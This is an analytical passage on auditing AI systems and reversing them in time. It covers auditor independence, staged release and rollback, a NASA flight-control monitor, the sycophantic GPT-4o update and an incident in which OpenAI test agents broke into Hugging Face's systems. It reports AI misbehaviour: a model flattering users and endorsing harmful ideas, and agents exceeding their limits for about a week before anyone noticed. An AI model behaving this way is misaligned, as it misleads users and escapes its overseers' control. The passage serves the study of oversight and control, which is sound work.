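Critics of outside audits object that an auditor who needs the company's goodwill will not look very hard. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a check on it, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor with such personal ties would often have to step aside.

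METR has criticised Anthropic's monitoring and suggested that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold, so its audits do appear to find problems. But nobody knows what a more independent auditor would have found with the same access. Gyges is also right about authority, which matters most when an auditor reaches a conclusion that the company wants to ignore.

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories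 they audited cut their emissions. The experiment shows that better rules can make the same kind of auditor much more honest, but it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

Financial auditing already has rules of this type. Casper and colleagues describe how US law limits auditors' conflicts of interest and requires auditors to follow common standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the board, which also inspects audit firms. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who led the design of the five-stage internal audit, has proposed with other colleagues a similar board to accredit AI auditors. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the EU already has *notified bodies*, independent organisations that member states appoint to assess certain high-risk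 products.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a less formal arrangement, calling on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges replies that a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The comparison would be much closer if a public body appointed the evaluators and the law guaranteed their access.

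A standing body would also need a definite standard to check systems against. In the Gujarat experiment, inspectors could compare a reading with a legal limit. Verma and colleagues point out that AI auditing lacks comparable standard tools and measures, and Cotra says much the same about the risk that people lose control of AI. Legal liability would give auditors a reason to be careful, but while standards are this vague, it might mainly lead them to write more cautious opinions. New York's experience suggests that a clear measure isn't enough, because employers there have an exact formula but mostly publish no results. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can also do harm by giving the public and regulators unjustified confidence in a system.

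### How long a finding lasts

Every audit under New York's law is valid for one year, even if the tool's developer retrains the tool the following week. Brecker and colleagues advised against such fixed terms for certificates.

How long an audit finding stays valid depends on what it is about. If an auditor proves that the bank's network refused an applicant because of her ethnic group, that remains true however often the network changes. A finding that the bank reviews every update before release holds until the bank stops doing so. A measured error rate may be out of date after the next update.

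It is less clear when METR's conclusion about Anthropic would stop holding. The conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so it would still hold after many small updates but might not after a single release that made the models much more capable. Anthropic partly addressed this in its 2025 pilot report by arguing that its assessment also covered future models within a stated scope. An auditor could do the same for a system that learns every night, using thresholds like those Ferrario and Hatherley propose for notifying users.

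Auditors also publish with a delay. METR's review of the models of 15 July appeared sixteen weeks later, in November. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing a single model on its release. A periodic review can also cover unreleased models that the company uses internally. If a system changes daily, though, the auditor would still need to learn about important changes between reviews, either through continuing access or because the company has a duty to report them.

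## Whether a deployed system can be stopped or reversed in time

An auditor who learns of a dangerous change can report it, but only somebody with control of the system can stop it. That person doesn't have to understand the model. A bank can switch off a loan model that none of its staff can explain, just as a passenger can pull a train's emergency cord without knowing how the engine works. Matthias argued that the maker of a learning machine can neither predict nor control it, but control can survive when prediction fails, provided that it works fast enough. Manheim and Homewood list this as a basic way for control to fail: the harm happens before the control, or the person operating it, can react. Roughly,

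$$\text{people affected} = \text{people reached per hour} \times (\text{hours to notice} + \text{hours to decide} + \text{hours to reverse}).$$

### From trial to shutdown

A company can reduce each of these numbers. The table lists the main mechanisms in the order they would normally apply to a new version.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Who decides | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial: the new version runs on real inputs, but nobody acts on its outputs | A planned update | Developers | Users have suffered no harm, so there is nothing to undo |
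| Staged release: a small share of users get the new version | Good results in the trial | A release manager, or software that widens the share while results stay good | Harm to the users who got it first |
| Automatic limit: simple code blocks an action or hands over to another system | A measurement passes a set value | Engineers, in advance | Harm that the set value doesn't cover |
| Rollback: the operator restores an earlier checkpoint | An alarm, complaints or an incident | Staff on duty, or their managers | Decisions people have already acted on, and notes or copies stored elsewhere |
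| Shutdown | Serious harm, and no earlier version that is safe | Senior managers, a regulator or a court | Past harm, and the loss to people who relied on the service |

A shadow trial can take little of specialists' time. Suppose a hospital runs new scan-reading software on 5,000 scans while its doctors see only the old version's results. If the two versions disagree on 100 scans, specialists need to check only those 100 to learn which version made fewer mistakes. The method works less well for a chatbot, because a user's second message replies to the old model's answer, and the new model might have led the conversation elsewhere. A shadow trial also can't show how a self-learning lift would behave, because the lift has to carry out its own decisions to learn.

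Staged release limits the harm done while people work out what is wrong. If a chat service handles 10 million conversations a day and its staff need two days to notice and reverse a bad update, a full release exposes 20 million conversations and a release to 1% of users exposes 200,000. This advantage is smaller for rare harms, because they take longer to detect in a small release. By the rule of three, staff would probably need about 300,000 conversations to see a harm that occurs once in 100,000, which would take three days at 1% and 43 minutes at full release. A company that widened the release after one day would have a 37% chance of having seen no cases.

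*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar build-up for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. On its own, a record of 10,000 hours without failure gives only about even odds of another 10,000. If engineers already have strong reasons to think the design has no faults, the same record can support about 100,000 more hours, which might cover the few copies in service in the first year. That year's experience then supports the next. The first users bear more risk than later ones, though Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable if the early risk is already low. The argument assumes that the future will resemble the past, and they name software updates as a threat to that assumption. Strictly speaking, a system that updates every night would have to restart its record after each update.

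Rollback requires an earlier version that still works. If a hospital has replaced its scanners since it saved the earlier model, that model may perform poorly on images from the new ones. The operator also has to restore the instructions and data preparation used with the earlier model, or the result will be another untested version.

Shutting down a deployed system requires something to take its place. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, airlines could use other aircraft. A hospital that shut down a scan-reading system could go back to having doctors read every scan, but only if it still employed enough doctors who had kept up the skill.

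### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these mechanisms in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The longer of OpenAI's two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model flattered people and also fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that it also endorsed harmful ideas.

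The update combined several changes, some meant to make better use of memory, recent data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial separately. An invented example shows how such changes can be harmless alone and harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If users' ratings make up a share $w$ of the total score,

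$$\text{frank} = 0.8 - 0.2w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

Flattery scores higher than frank answers once $w$ passes 0.4. If $w$ starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.15, either change alone raises it to 0.35, and frank answers still score higher. Both changes together raise it to 0.5, and training favours flattery.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. The model generally did well on the standard test sets, including those on behaviour. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch this problem. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had researchers working on related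 problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no release test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and released the update.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for getting good ratings.

The ChatGPT release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults. The release was fully reversed about five days after it reached its first users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if one in 100,000 had acted on a harmful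 reply, 5,000 people would have done so. The staged part of the release lasted about a day, which was too short to catch a problem that took until Sunday to become clear.

Checks at each stage of a lifecycle audit could have caught part of this:

| Stage | What an auditor could have found |
|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it |
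| Data | People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings are a biased measure of quality |
| Training | The changes together gave the main reward less influence |
| Testing | The A/B test partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to win |
| Release | Managers overrode the testers' doubts because users liked the model |
| Use | A daily sample of conversations, checked for flattery, might have revealed the problem before Sunday |
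| Reversal | Restoring the old version would take about a day |

Most of these findings are much easier to make afterwards. The purpose check needs the least hindsight, because an auditor could have compared the written rules with the tests without knowing which rule the model would break.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates before release, and to announce even small changes and their known limitations. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could now block a release based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results looked good. This is probably the most useful change, since only the testers had noticed a problem. But it will delay some good updates, and it depends on managers accepting those delays. Goldman (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix for the flattery itself.

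### A simple monitor around a learning controller

Engineers have a faster method for machines whose safe range they can define. A learning controller runs the machine, and a simple monitor hands over to a conventional controller if something goes wrong. NASA tested this in 2006 on a modified F-15 fighter, whose neural network learned in flight to compensate for simulated damage, such as a tail surface stuck in one position. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the learning rule ran 80 times a second. No pilot could review changes at that rate, so the limits and monitors ran on a separate flight-critical processor.

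Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, worried most about a fault that would push a control surface hard in one direction and keep it there. Their original monitor disconnected the network when the aircraft passed certain limits, including one on acceleration. When they inserted such a fault during development, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, six times the acceleration of gravity, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. With a similar fault in roll, the monitor never disconnected the network because sideways acceleration stayed below the limit.

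They therefore added a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It keeps a slowly moving window around the current command. Inside the window, the network can change its command at any speed. A command that reaches the edge can change no faster than the window moves, and the network has to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controls take over. A command outside a wider, fixed range disconnects the network at once.

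Suppose the window extends 50 units on either side of the command and moves by 50 units a second. If a fault drives the pitch command steadily upwards, the command reaches 50, rises to 55 over the next tenth of a second, and then no longer controls the aircraft. If compensating for damage requires a command of 200, the network can reach it in about four seconds by moving no faster than the window. With the real limiter, the same inserted fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g. In other simulated faults, loads on the front of the fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80% with it.

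Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the limiter caused no needless handovers in normal flying and a few in aggressive flying. The pilots tried mild simulated failures before severe ones, and a control room confirmed each switch they set. The network generally improved the response in pitch, but pilots' corrections now tended to set off a rolling oscillation. The flights' safety did not depend on the network working well or on anyone being able to explain its weights.

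The monitor could enforce only limits it could calculate on board. The engineers also wanted to limit the loads on the aircraft's structure, but their load model needed too much memory for the flight computer and was not accurate enough. Instead, they flew only manoeuvres whose worst predicted load was within 70% of the design limit. The conventional controls also had to be able to take over safely. The engineers ruled out larger simulated failures partly because suddenly switching back to those controls would have jolted the aircraft too much.

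Bloomfield and Rushby recommend pairing a learned component with a guard and a fallback because they think nobody can yet understand a learned component well enough to assure its safety directly, and testing alone would take too long. The standard for catastrophic failures in airliners is no more than one in a billion hours, and engineers would need to run a system for about 115,000 years to show by testing that it meets that standard. In the recommended design, the strongest evidence only has to cover the guard and the fallback, which can be much simpler than the learned component. For example, conventional navigation software can check that an AI-controlled drone stays within a set block of airspace and steer it back if it doesn't.

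A self-driving car is harder to guard. The rule "do not hit a pedestrian" is easy to write down, but the guard has to locate the pedestrians, and it usually needs machine learning to do that. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her. Its software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and so never correctly predicted her path. Even a guard with a perfect rule about pedestrians would have had bad information. An emergency brake that uses simpler sensors would help, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it doesn't cover every kind of collision and that abrupt braking is itself undesirable.

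Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple limit is enough, for instance by giving a driverless bus its own track. Otherwise they can use a second learned system to guard the first, but a scene that confuses one may well confuse the other. If each system failed once in 10,000 cases and their failures were independent, both would fail only once in 100 million cases, but no feasible amount of testing can establish that independence.

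The GPT-4o update had no equivalent of a limit on g, because nobody can write a formula for when encouragement becomes flattery the way they can write a few lines of code to cap a loan. OpenAI could use another language model to score replies for sycophancy and stop a release if the average score rose. That would be faster than waiting for complaints, but the second model would also have learned its standard from examples, so somebody would have to check it.

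### What a reversal leaves behind

Some decisions are easy to correct. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a bank that discovers a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it. Restoring the old model does not undo a late cancer diagnosis or Zillow's purchase of a house. For such decisions, how quickly the error is detected matters more than how quickly the model is rolled back.

Restoring an earlier version of a model also leaves the system's stored notes about users in place. OpenAI found that these notes sometimes made ChatGPT's flattery worse, but had no evidence that they generally did. If the faulty version had saved a note that a user's reckless business plan was brilliant, the restored version could read that note and build on it. An operator would have to find the faulty version's notes, which is possible only if each one has a date or version number. The operator would also have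 to keep the faulty version's conversations out of later training data.

If a developer has published a model's weights, other people can keep running the model after the developer withdraws it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Manheim and Homewood think releasing weights can still be reasonable, but say the developer should first argue that the foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits.

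People also adapt to a system, so taking it away can harm them. OpenAI wrote that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Users who liked the flattering version may well have felt its removal as a loss. NASA's pilots adapted within a few flights. One rated a simulated tail failure as a serious problem at first and as fairly mild on a later flight. Professionals who adapt to working with software can lose the skills they would need without it, so a hospital that wants the option of switching its software off should have doctors read some scans unaided.

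AI agents make reversal harder because they can do a lot before anyone reviews their actions. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were not a public product, but the timing is good evidence of how fast agents can act. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that hundreds of agents joined part of the attack within hours, while OpenAI did not learn of the breach for about a week. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Reviewing each for one minute would take a person about 37 eight-hour days. Requiring a person to approve every action would slow the agents down, but reviewers with that much to read tend to start approving without looking.

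OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also shows that stopping a system may not solve the problem. Agents caused an outage in OpenAI's own infrastructure on 4 July. Staff repaired the affected service and resumed the tests, and by 8 July agents were again acting outside their limits. The alert that led to the discovery came eleven days later, on 19 July. OpenAI then began to stop the runs, and it later isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, which the earlier repair had left unchanged.

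OpenAI concluded that safeguards need to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Software could, for example, suspend a test automatically after any unexpected contact with an outside system, though this would interrupt some harmless tests. Slow review was only one cause of the delay. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool had flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, and that OpenAI let the run continue until the outage a week later. An automatic stop would have helped at that point only if OpenAI had already decided that such a warning was enough to end the run.
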